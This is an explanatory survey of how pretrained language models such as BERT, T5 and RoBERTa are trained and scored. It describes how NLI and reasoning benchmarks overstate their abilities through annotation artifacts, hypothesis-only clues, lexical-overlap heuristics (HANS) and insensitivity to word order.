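# Weaknesses of pretrained language models that standard benchmarks miss

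## The models, the tasks and how they are scored

A pretrained language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in a large body of text. Its makers then adapt it to particular tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether a film review is favourable. The approach took over research on language understanding after 2018, when Google released a model named BERT. Google's T5 followed in 2019 and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The best of these models approached and then passed human scores on the standard tests of those years. Meanwhile, researchers kept finding short, plain examples that the models got wrong and that the standard tests rarely contained.

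These models are old, and the leading models of 2026 are far stronger. A mistake that BERT made in 2019 is not evidence about the newer models unless someone repeats the test on them. Small BERT-type networks are still in use because they take little compute to run, and researchers still train and study them. The question BERT raised about what a high test score is evidence of is also still relevant.

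### From predicting words to doing tasks

Pretraining needs no labelled data, because the text itself supplies the answers. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model of the same name on English Wikipedia and a corpus of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. Their program alters the text by first picking 15% of the word pieces (short words, or fragments of longer ones) at random. In "my dog is hairy" it might pick "hairy". It replaces 80% of the chosen pieces with a blank and 10% with a random piece ("my dog is apple"), and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The network assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary of 30,000, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the sum of log p(original piece | altered text) over the chosen positions. The network can use the words on both sides of each position. A second exercise trained BERT to tell whether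 one passage followed another in the source. The larger of BERT's two versions has 340 million weights, or parameters.

The model learns what counts as a contradiction or a bad review only during fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues put a special marker in front of every input. Once the network has processed the text, the marker's position holds a vector C, a list of 1,024 numbers in the larger version. One new layer, a matrix W with a row for each possible label, turns C into probabilities by the formula softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax rescales a set of scores so that they are positive and sum to one. A task with three labels adds 3,072 weights to the existing 340 million, and fine-tuning adjusts them all. This took at most an hour on a single unit of Google's specialised hardware.

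T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, with no classifier on top. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, pretrained it by removing short stretches of text from web pages and training the network to write the missing words. Fine-tuning keeps the same format. A prefix names the task, the example follows, and the target output is the word for the right label. If the model wrote "hamburger" where only three labels were possible, they would count it as an error, but they never saw this happen. They also tested the effect of pretraining. A small version of the model trained only on the labelled tasks averaged 66.2 on a suite of language tests, against 83.3 for the same network with pretraining. On reading comprehension, the share of exactly correct answers was 50.3% without pretraining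 and 80.9% with it.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters that predicts each word from the words before it, without fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues wrote some solved examples into the input, typically between 10 and 100, added an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text, with no change to its weights. This is called few-shot prompting; one-shot prompting uses a single solved example and zero-shot prompting only an instruction. One advantage, according to Brown and colleagues, is that a model that never trains on a narrow dataset has less opportunity to absorb that dataset's quirks. In 2020, though, the best fine-tuned models were usually much more accurate.

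### Four tasks

Most of the evidence about these models comes from four tasks.

**Natural language inference (NLI)** is the task of classifying how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). In an example of entailment from Raffel and colleagues, the premise is "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis is "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity". If the hypothesis were "I am fond of pigeons", the label would be contradiction. The two large datasets are SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), with about 550,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions, and MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), with 393,000 training pairs. MNLI's premises come from ten kinds of source, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech.

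**Reading comprehension** here means SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. It holds about 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia passages, and the answer to each is a stretch of the passage. In an invented example, the passage contains "The Nile flows north through Egypt into the Mediterranean Sea", the question is "Where does the Nile end?", and the answer is "Mediterranean Sea". BERT chooses the first and last words of the answer. Fine-tuning adds two vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. If Tᵢ is the network's vector for word i, the stretch from word i to word j scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and BERT gives the highest-scoring stretch as its answer. A later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds questions that the passage does not answer.

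The **sentiment analysis** task is SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It contains sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. For example, "A warm and funny film" would be labeled positive.

**Duplicate-question detection** uses Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset from the question-and-answer site Quora. The model has to classify whether two questions mean the same thing. For example, "How can I learn to swim?" is a duplicate of "What is the best way to learn swimming?" but not of "How can I teach my son to swim?"

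### Held-out data, accuracy and F1

The makers of a dataset usually divide its examples into three parts. A model trains on the largest part. Researchers use a smaller part, the development set, to make choices such as how long to train, and they use the held-out test set only to score the model. Without this division, a model that had memorised every example would get a perfect score. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) also kept the test labels private for four of the datasets in *GLUE*, a suite of nine language tasks that includes MNLI, SST-2 and QQP. A research team uploads its model's answers to a website, which returns a score.

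This guards well against memorising, but the test examples are still the same kind as the training examples because both come from the same collection. MNLI is a partial exception because one section of its test set draws on genres that the training set lacks. BERT scored 85.9% on that section and 86.7% on the familiar genres.

Accuracy is the share of examples that a model gets right, and it is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In QQP, 63% of the pairs are not duplicates, so on data with that mix a program that always answers "not a duplicate" is 63% accurate. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also report F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of pairs the model labels as duplicates that really are duplicates, and recall R is the share of real duplicates that the model finds. The program that always answers "not a duplicate" finds none, so its F1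 is 0. On SQuAD, F1 compares the words in the system's answer with those in the reference answer. If a system answers "Mediterranean" where the reference answer is "Mediterranean Sea", its precision is 1, its recall is ½ and its F1 is 0.67, but its score on exact match, a stricter measure, is 0.

### What a human baseline measures

The human score on a leaderboard depends on who took the test. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman (2019, *Human vs. Muppet*) hired online workers without special expertise. Each worker read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples, and those who got at least 65% right could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test examples per task (145 for the smallest task), and the majority vote counted as the human answer. The average human score was 87.1.

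Nangia and Bowman call this a conservative estimate of human performance, and their results on QQP support this. The workers reached 80.4% accuracy and BERT 89.3%. BERT probably did better because it had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs and could learn how Quora labels duplicates, not because it understood the questions better than people did. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions for the workers that matched those labels. On the examples where all five workers agreed, the human average over the nine tasks rises to 93.7 and BERT's only to 83.5.

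SQuAD's human score is even rougher. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) explain in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that at least three workers answered each question in the original version, and the dataset's makers took one answer as the human prediction and the rest as the truth. The human score therefore drops when two sensible readers mark slightly different stretches of the passage, and Tedeschi and colleagues think the resulting F1 of 91.2 probably underestimates people. A combination of several BERT models reached 93.2 in 2018.

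So a model "above the human baseline" agrees with a dataset's labels more often than a few briefly trained workers do. That was a real achievement for the time, but a much smaller one than reading better than people would be.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE, 2018 to 2021

According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, Sam Bowman, a computational linguist at New York University, doubted in 2017 that computers understood what they read and wanted measurable evidence. He and his collaborators published GLUE in April 2018 to test this. BERT scored 80.5 that autumn, nearly eight points more than OpenAI's first GPT model. By early July 2019, about fifteen months after GLUE's release, a model named XLNet had scored 88.4, above the human score of 87.1.

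GLUE's makers already had a successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six others. They chose the new tasks to be too hard for the systems of the day but manageable for most college-educated English speakers. They also limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, to prevent anyone from fitting a model to the hidden labels by trial and error. BERT trailed people by about 20 points, a gap they expected to be hard to close, but T5 came within a point of the human score in October 2019. Microsoft's DeBERTa, a refinement of BERT with 1.5 billion parameters (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020), was the first single model to pass the human average, and a combination of DeBERTa models led the public ranking on 6 January 2021.

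| | GLUE | SuperGLUE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 89.8 | Nangia and Bowman; Wang and colleagues |
| BERT (2018), fine-tuned | 80.5 | 69.0 | Devlin and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| XLNet (2019), fine-tuned | 88.4 | – | Wang and colleagues |
| T5 (2019), fine-tuned | 90.3 | 88.9 | Raffel and colleagues |
| GPT-3 (2020), 32 examples in the prompt | – | 71.8 | Brown and colleagues |
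| DeBERTa (2021), single model | – | 89.9 | He and colleagues |
| DeBERTa (2021), combination | – | 90.3 | He and colleagues |

All of these figures are averages over tasks, so a machine can have a higher average than people without beating them on every task, as the AI Index (2021) pointed out. T5 beat the human scores on SuperGLUE's two long reading tasks by so much that Raffel and colleagues suspected the scoring favoured machine-made answers. But people scored 100% on two small tasks, one about cause and effect and one about what a pronoun refers to, where T5 scored 94.8% and 93.8%. GPT-3's results were more uneven. It came close to the best fine-tuned models on some tasks, but scored 49.4%, no better than chance, when asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

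Brown and colleagues, who built some of these models, warned that a fine-tuned model with a score nominally at human level may be much weaker at the underlying task than the score suggests. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) reports a test of four NLI models, including BERT, on pairs such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The models' answers fitted a crude rule of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.

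A rule of that kind is a shortcut: it gives the right answer on most examples in a dataset without doing the task the dataset is meant to represent. Researchers exposed this one by building sentences around it, and others later had people write examples against a live model until it made a mistake. On MNLI's ordinary test pairs, BERT scored 86.7% in the familiar genres and 85.9% in the others, between five and seven points below Nangia and Bowman's workers. Those scores give no sign that the model confuses the person who pays with the person who gets the money.

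## Clues that annotators leave in the data

Matching words between two sentences can raise a model's score only if those matches help predict the label in the dataset. In SNLI and MNLI, many of the patterns that make such rules work come from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. A pattern that comes from how people wrote the examples and gives away the label is called an annotation artifact.

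### How the clues get in

To build SNLI and MNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked for three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggest that the workers used a few tricks to write quickly. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker's true sentence, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", stays safely true by leaving out who the people are and giving a rough number. The possible sentence, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a purpose that the premise neither confirms nor rules out. The false sentence uses a negation: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

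Each of the three is a sound example of its label, but problems arise when thousands of workers write sentences by the same recipes. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are common in true hypotheses, where they replace the dog, the guitar and the beach of the premise. Possible hypotheses often contain "because", adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", or superlatives. False ones often contain "nobody", "no" or "never", or one of a few words that contradict many different premises. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is probably common because so many of the photos behind SNLI show dogs.

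SNLI's instructions to annotators probably contributed to the clues in its data. They paired a sample premise, "Two dogs are running through a field", with a true hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", and one that might be true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The words "animals" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" became a sign of the neutral label.

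Length also predicts the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have written many true sentences by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

To find the words that go with each label, Gururangan and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information (PMI) over the training data:

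PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together. The denominator is how often they would do so if they were independent, so a word unrelated to the label has a PMI of 0. With three equally common labels, the maximum is log 3, or about 1.1, for a word that occurs under only one label. Rare words can reach that maximum by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing PMI. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 103, 100 and 100 and a PMI near 0, while one that occurs 2,000 times, also only in contradictions, still has a PMI of about 1.0.

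Even the words that best indicate a label are uncommon. In SNLI, none of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. A program therefore has to combine many of these clues to exploit them, which is easy for a text classifier.

### Guessing the label without the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier given only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis. Nobody can do natural language inference this way, because the label describes a relation between the two sentences. If the classifier still scores higher than always guessing the most common label would, the hypotheses must contain clues to the label.

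Gururangan and colleagues tested whether fastText, a simple off-the-shelf text classifier, could label examples from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. It uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. On SNLI it got 67.0% right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it got 53.9% in genres it was trained on and 52.3% in other genres, against about 35%. The hypotheses in both datasets therefore contain clues to the label, though weaker ones in MNLI.

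This shows that the clues exist, but a model that sees both sentences might not use them. To test whether such models do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an Easy set, containing the pairs that fastText got right without the premise, and a Hard set, containing the rest. They trained three of the strongest NLI networks of the time on the normal training data. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. On MNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard.

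Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports that, but DIIN must also have used the premise a good deal to score 72.7% on the Hard set. FastText scores zero there by construction, so a model that had learned only what fastText learned would too. Some of the gap may also have other causes, since pairs with a doubtful label or odd wording are likely to end up in the Hard set and would be difficult for any model.

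DIIN did not have BERT's kind of pretraining. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested newer models on the same Hard set from SNLI. BERT scored 80.3%, XLNet 80.7% and RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's design and much more training text, 82.7%. All three scored between 90.5% and 91.7% on the full test set. BERT beat DIIN by 4 points on the full set and by nearly 8 on the Hard set, so pretraining helped most on examples where the clues were no use.

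Pretrained models can still be misled by phrases that tend to occur with one label. Liu and colleagues identified phrases of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that go with one label more than 80% of the time in SNLI's training data. Their hard set contains the 327 test pairs in which every such phrase is associated with the wrong label. In one pair, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis begins "A gentleman with no chest hair". The correct label is entailment, but 82.7% of hypotheses containing "no" are contradictions. BERT scored 71.2% on the hard set and 98.2% on the 1,760 pairs in which every such phrase is associated with the right label.

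### Why deleting the easy examples creates new clues

Filtering out the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right does not solve the problem, as Gururangan and colleagues explain, because it can create new clues. Suppose that 100 hypotheses contain the word "no", of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments. A classifier learns that "no" means contradiction, and the filter deletes the 80 examples it gets right. None of the remaining 20 is a contradiction, so a model trained on the filtered data can learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

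Deleting easy examples also removes good ones. A model should learn that a dog is an animal, and the pairs that teach this are often easy. The problem is that the clues are spread unevenly across the labels, not that any single pair is bad, so Gururangan and colleagues think it would be better to balance the clues than to remove them.

Deleting every example that contains a clue may leave little training data. When Liu and colleagues removed every SNLI training pair containing a phrase that appears with one label more than half the time, only 4% of the pairs remained. Raising the threshold to 80% left 67%. Less drastic ways of training against the clues have had more success, though they also have drawbacks.

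### The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

A dataset can be balanced if it has the right structure, and in one case balancing completely changed how capable BERT appeared. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test about the unstated assumptions in arguments, which philosophers call warrants. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" depends on the assumption that getting wet is bad. If getting wet were good, the same reason would support the opposite conclusion.

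Each item in the test gives a claim (C), a reason (R) and two possible warrants, and the model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant (W) is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google". The alternative (A) is "All other search engines redirect to Google", which would mean that people can't really avoid Google and so would support the opposite claim. R and W imply C, while R and A imply not-C.

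The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has 1,970 items, including 1,210 for training and 444 for testing, with arguments taken from readers' comments on 188 *New York Times* debates. Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, report that workers wrote the wrong warrant first, then changed as little as possible to make it correct. They trace the main artifact to workers' habit of adding "not" to reverse a warrant's meaning. Usually adding it to the wrong warrant would explain why "not" appears more often in the correct one.

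In a 2018 competition on this task, where guessing gives 50%, the best system scored 71.2% and the second best 60.6%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then fine-tuned the large version of BERT 20 times from different random starting points. The best run scored 77.0% and the median run 71.2%, while five runs failed to learn at all. People scored 79.8% without training in the task and 90.9% with it. Niven and Kao found even BERT's median score suspiciously high, because the model had no obvious source for the knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the items require.

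They looked for words that give the answer away and described each one with two numbers. A cue applies to an item if it occurs in one of the two warrants but not in the other. Its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the correct one:

productivity = (items where the cue applies and marks the correct warrant) / (items where the cue applies)

A cue's coverage is the share of items where it applies, and its productivity is the share of those items where it points to the right answer. A cue is useful when its productivity is above 0.5, the rate for guessing between two options. Over the whole dataset, "not" has a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. A program that picks the warrant with "not" whenever the cue applies, and otherwise guesses at random, would be right in 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57% of cases.

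That is well short of BERT's 77%, and "not" is an even weaker cue on the test items alone. Its productivity there is 0.52 and its coverage 0.77, so the same program would score about 51.5%. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot", but the word counts alone do not explain BERT's score.

Removing parts of the input gives better evidence. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, so there was no argument for a warrant to complete. The best run still scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. They add these gains of four and two points to the 71 to get 77, which they think accounts for all of BERT's performance.

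This sum is not convincing because it compares the best of many runs in each setting. The median score was 67.5% with the warrants alone, but 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added. Gains from separate experiments also need not add up. The experiments do show that BERT got most of the way to its best score without seeing an argument.

Niven and Kao tested for such clues by making a second version of every item, with the claim negated and the correct answer swapped. This works because the reason and the wrong warrant together imply the opposite claim. For example, the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason stays the same, and "All other search engines redirect to Google" becomes the correct warrant. With both versions in the test set, each warrant is correct once and wrong once, so any rule that uses only the warrants scores exactly 50%.

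Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on this mirrored set. The best run scored 53% and the median 50%. Rodrigues and colleagues ran a similar check on six systems from the 2018 competition. The winner's score fell from 71.4% in their rerun to 50.0%, and the highest score of the six was 55.5%.

### Had BERT learned nothing?

Niven and Kao wrote that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is close to right for the model they trained, which lost almost all of its success on the mirrored data. But the result doesn't show that BERT, or a model like it, could not have learned the task. There were only 1,210 original training items, and attending to words such as "not" helped to answer them, so training did little to make a model learn a harder solution. Niven and Kao call BERT a very strong learner. On the items that were easy for it, it relied on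 "not" less than simpler networks did, which suggests that it had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues.

In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested models that had never trained on the task and so could not have learned its clues. They joined the reason, one warrant and the claim into a single text and averaged the log-probability that the model gave to each word. The warrant that made the text more probable counted as the model's answer. BERT-large scored 47.7% on the original items and 51.7% on the mirrored ones, so it showed no sign of ability before fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large scored 59.9% on the mirrored items.

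Later models fine-tuned on mirrored data scored much higher. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco et al., 2021) reports an average of 81.5% over five runs for RoBERTa-large and 74.3% for T5-large. But without the reason, given only the claim and the two warrants, RoBERTa still scored 78.5%, against 83.1% with the full input in the same comparison. Branco and colleagues take this as a strong sign that some shortcut remains.

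Mirroring balances the warrants but not the combinations of claim and warrant, so a model can still use a shortcut. The rule "choose the warrant with 'not' if the claim has 'not', and otherwise choose the one without it" gets both versions of the Google item right with no knowledge of monopolies. Niven and Kao found that BERT also beat chance when they trained it on mirrored items, which they attributed to patterns across claims and warrants. They therefore trained on the original items only, so RoBERTa's 81.5% and BERT's 53% come from different experiments. Branco and colleagues used Niven and Kao's method to search for leftover word cues and found no strong ones. On mirrored data, however, every word in the warrants has a productivity of exactly 0.5, so that method cannot find a rule that also depends on the claim.

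Some of the 78.5% may also come from understanding how the statements relate. A person could see, without reading the reason, that "All other search engines redirect to Google" fits "Google is a harmful monopoly" better than its denial. Testing people on the same reduced items would help show how much such understanding contributes.

The best evidence that RoBERTa had some real ability comes from a version that had not trained on the argument dataset. Branco and colleagues fine-tuned it on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and it scored 62.7% on the mirrored arguments. This is close to the 59.9% that Zhou and colleagues got without any fine-tuning. Clues specific to the argument dataset cannot explain either score, so RoBERTa could do a little of the task. It is unclear how much of the rise from about 60% to 81.5% came from understanding.

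| Model (large versions) | Fine-tuned on | Score on mirrored items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018), best run | original items | 53% | Niven and Kao |
| BERT (2018) | nothing | 51.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
| RoBERTa (2019) | nothing | 59.9% | Zhou and colleagues |
| RoBERTa (2019) | CommonsenseQA | 62.7% | Branco and colleagues |
| T5 (2019) | mirrored items | 74.3% | Branco and colleagues |
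| RoBERTa (2019) | mirrored items | 81.5% | Branco and colleagues |
| RoBERTa (2019), reason removed | mirrored items | 78.5% | Branco and colleagues |

COPA, the small cause-and-effect task in SuperGLUE, has a flaw similar to the argument task's. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues found that some words appear more often in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, and presented evidence that BERT exploits this pattern. They also built a balanced version of the dataset.

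Researchers still use the argument task. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) include it among 46 tests of argumentation for current language models and credit the original dataset, not the mirrored one. The risk is smaller in their main setting because a model gets instructions and at most four solved examples, and has little opportunity to learn which words mark the right answer.

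### Clues that identify the writer

Besides the habits that many workers share, individual workers have their own, and a few workers often write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied this in three datasets in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* MNLI had 380 writers, CommonsenseQA had 132 for its 11,096 examples, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, had 84 for its 5,457. One person wrote 24% of the OpenBookQA examples.

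Knowing who wrote a question should not help anyone answer it. But when the smaller version of BERT was fine-tuned with the writer's identity code added to each example, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that difference could easily be chance.

Models do not normally get a code identifying the writer, so Geva and colleagues next trained BERT to recognise each dataset's five most productive writers from the text alone. Its F1 scores for these writers were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and below 0.5 on MNLI. On OpenBookQA, it scored 0.8 for the most productive writer.

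The third experiment by Geva and colleagues bears most directly on test scores. In an ordinary random split, the same people write the training and test examples. The researchers instead held out all the examples by five less productive writers at a time and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On the other two datasets, it fell in about half the cases, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

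A model may score lower on an unseen writer's questions because those questions are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of the held-out examples from each of the most productive writers, one writer at a time, into the training data, keeping its size constant. If the questions were just hard, this should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked exposure to the writer's style. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, so the drops there seem to reflect difficulty, perhaps because MNLI is so large and spreads the work more evenly among writers. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test sets.

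### Newer models and machine-written data

SNLI still contains the same clues that it did for models trained in 2018. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a small BERT-type network, on SNLI. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always with the label contradiction. The label is also contradiction in 93% of cases for "at home" and 85% for "a cat".

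Román Jaimes argues that NLI models should be judged against the hypothesis-only score, not the 33.3% expected from random guessing. This puts ELECTRA-Small's 89.4% 28 points above the baseline instead of 56. Even 28 points may be generous, because a hypothesis-only score measures only how much one classifier learned from the clues in the hypotheses, and fastText had already reached 67.0% on SNLI from hypotheses alone in 2018.

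Replacing hurried workers with a language model can make the labels even easier to guess from the hypotheses alone. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b) the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained BERT-based hypothesis-only classifiers on the results. These scored 72% on the human-written sentences, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

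The models left much the same clues as the workers, but more often. They wrote "person" and "outdoors" in true sentences, added intentions and friendships to the possible ones, and picked an incompatible activity for the false ones. GPT-4 most often picked "swimming in a pool", which occurs in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Several of the give-away words, such as "couch", came from the instructions, as "animals" and "outdoors" had for the human workers. A classifier trained on the human sentences, and given no premises, did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on human ones (72%).

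Checking the labels for accuracy would not have revealed that they could often be guessed without the premise. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. Of the three models, GPT-4 followed the instructions most accurately, but its hypotheses were the easiest to label without the premise.

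## Judging by shared words and ignoring word order

A model that sees both sentences of an NLI pair, rather than only the hypothesis, can take the shortcut of answering "entailment" when their words match. Some researchers tested for this by writing pairs with matching words but grammar that rules out entailment, to see whether the model would still answer "entailment". Others scrambled ordinary test sentences into nonsense to see whether the model's answers would stay the same.

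### The three rules behind HANS

Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen took the first approach in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, meaning a test set designed to check for one suspected weakness or skill. HANS tests whether a model relies on any of three rules it could have learned from MNLI, where 2,158 training pairs fit the broadest rule and only 261 contradict it.

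The lexical overlap rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, in any order. The subsequence rule also requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words from the premise. The constituent rule further requires that run to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

| Rule | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
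|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

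McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates and made sure the pairs for a broad rule did not also fall under a narrower one.

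Two controls in HANS rule out other explanations for a wrong answer. First, almost any noun in HANS can sensibly be the subject or object of almost any verb, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it describes something absurd, such as a book reading a student. Second, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction that the test requires. For example, a model must have learned that a whole clause can follow "believed" to see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer".

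"Right for the Wrong Reasons: Diagnosing Syntactic Heuristics in Natural Language Inference" fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI and trained three older networks on MNLI without BERT's pretraining. It counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed", because it is often unclear which of the two fits a HANS pair. All four networks scored between 93% and 100% on the entailed pairs for each rule. On the non-entailed pairs, where guessing gives 50%, nine of the twelve scores were below 10%. The highest score was BERT's 16%, on two of the rules, although BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test.

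A program that always answered "entailment" would get the same lopsided result on HANS, but it would score only about a third on MNLI. BERT's errors therefore depend on the kind of sentence pair, as they would if it used the overlap rule. Its six HANS scores average about 55%, which looks like guessing and hides how regular its answers were.

BERT did not always apply the rules, however, and its accuracy varied by template. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object and on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". It got 39% on conjunctions, where "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists". The 39% overstates how well BERT handles conjunctions, because it also wrongly labeled as non-entailment 23% of the conjunction pairs where the premise does entail the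 hypothesis.

BERT's results on "if" and "unless" are better evidence of some understanding. It correctly rejected half of the pairs whose hypothesis was the clause after one of these words, and accepted nearly all the pairs with words like "because", where the sentence does entail that clause. But its accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis was the other clause. For example, it treated "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" as entailing that the doctors resigned.

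HANS is hard for people too, but unlike the models, online workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair. They got 77% of the non-entailed pairs and 75% of the entailed pairs right, after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 workers for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT's exact scores on HANS depend partly on chance in training. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that HANS scores varied widely among 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data.

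### Scrambled sentences

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, turned ordinary test sentences into nonsense and tested the smaller version of RoBERTa on them, fine-tuned for each task. In one MNLI pair, they sorted the words of the hypothesis "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" alphabetically, which gave "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa still classified the pair as entailment, and its probability for that label fell from 0.99 to 0.97.

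RoBERTa kept its original label for 79.1% of MNLI pairs when the hypothesis's words were sorted alphabetically, and for 79.4% when the words were shuffled so that no two original neighbours stayed together. Labels picked at random would match 33.3% of the time. With shuffled words, the model kept 88.4% of its labels on QQP's duplicate questions and 84.8% on SST-2's film reviews. Gupta and colleagues showed samples of the reordered texts to online workers, who judged about 95% of them incomprehensible.

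Another of their experiments supports the HANS result without using HANS's artificial sentences. They replaced each MNLI hypothesis with the words of its premise in alphabetical order. These new hypotheses were meaningless but shared all their words with the premises, and RoBERTa classified 90.5% of the pairs as entailment.

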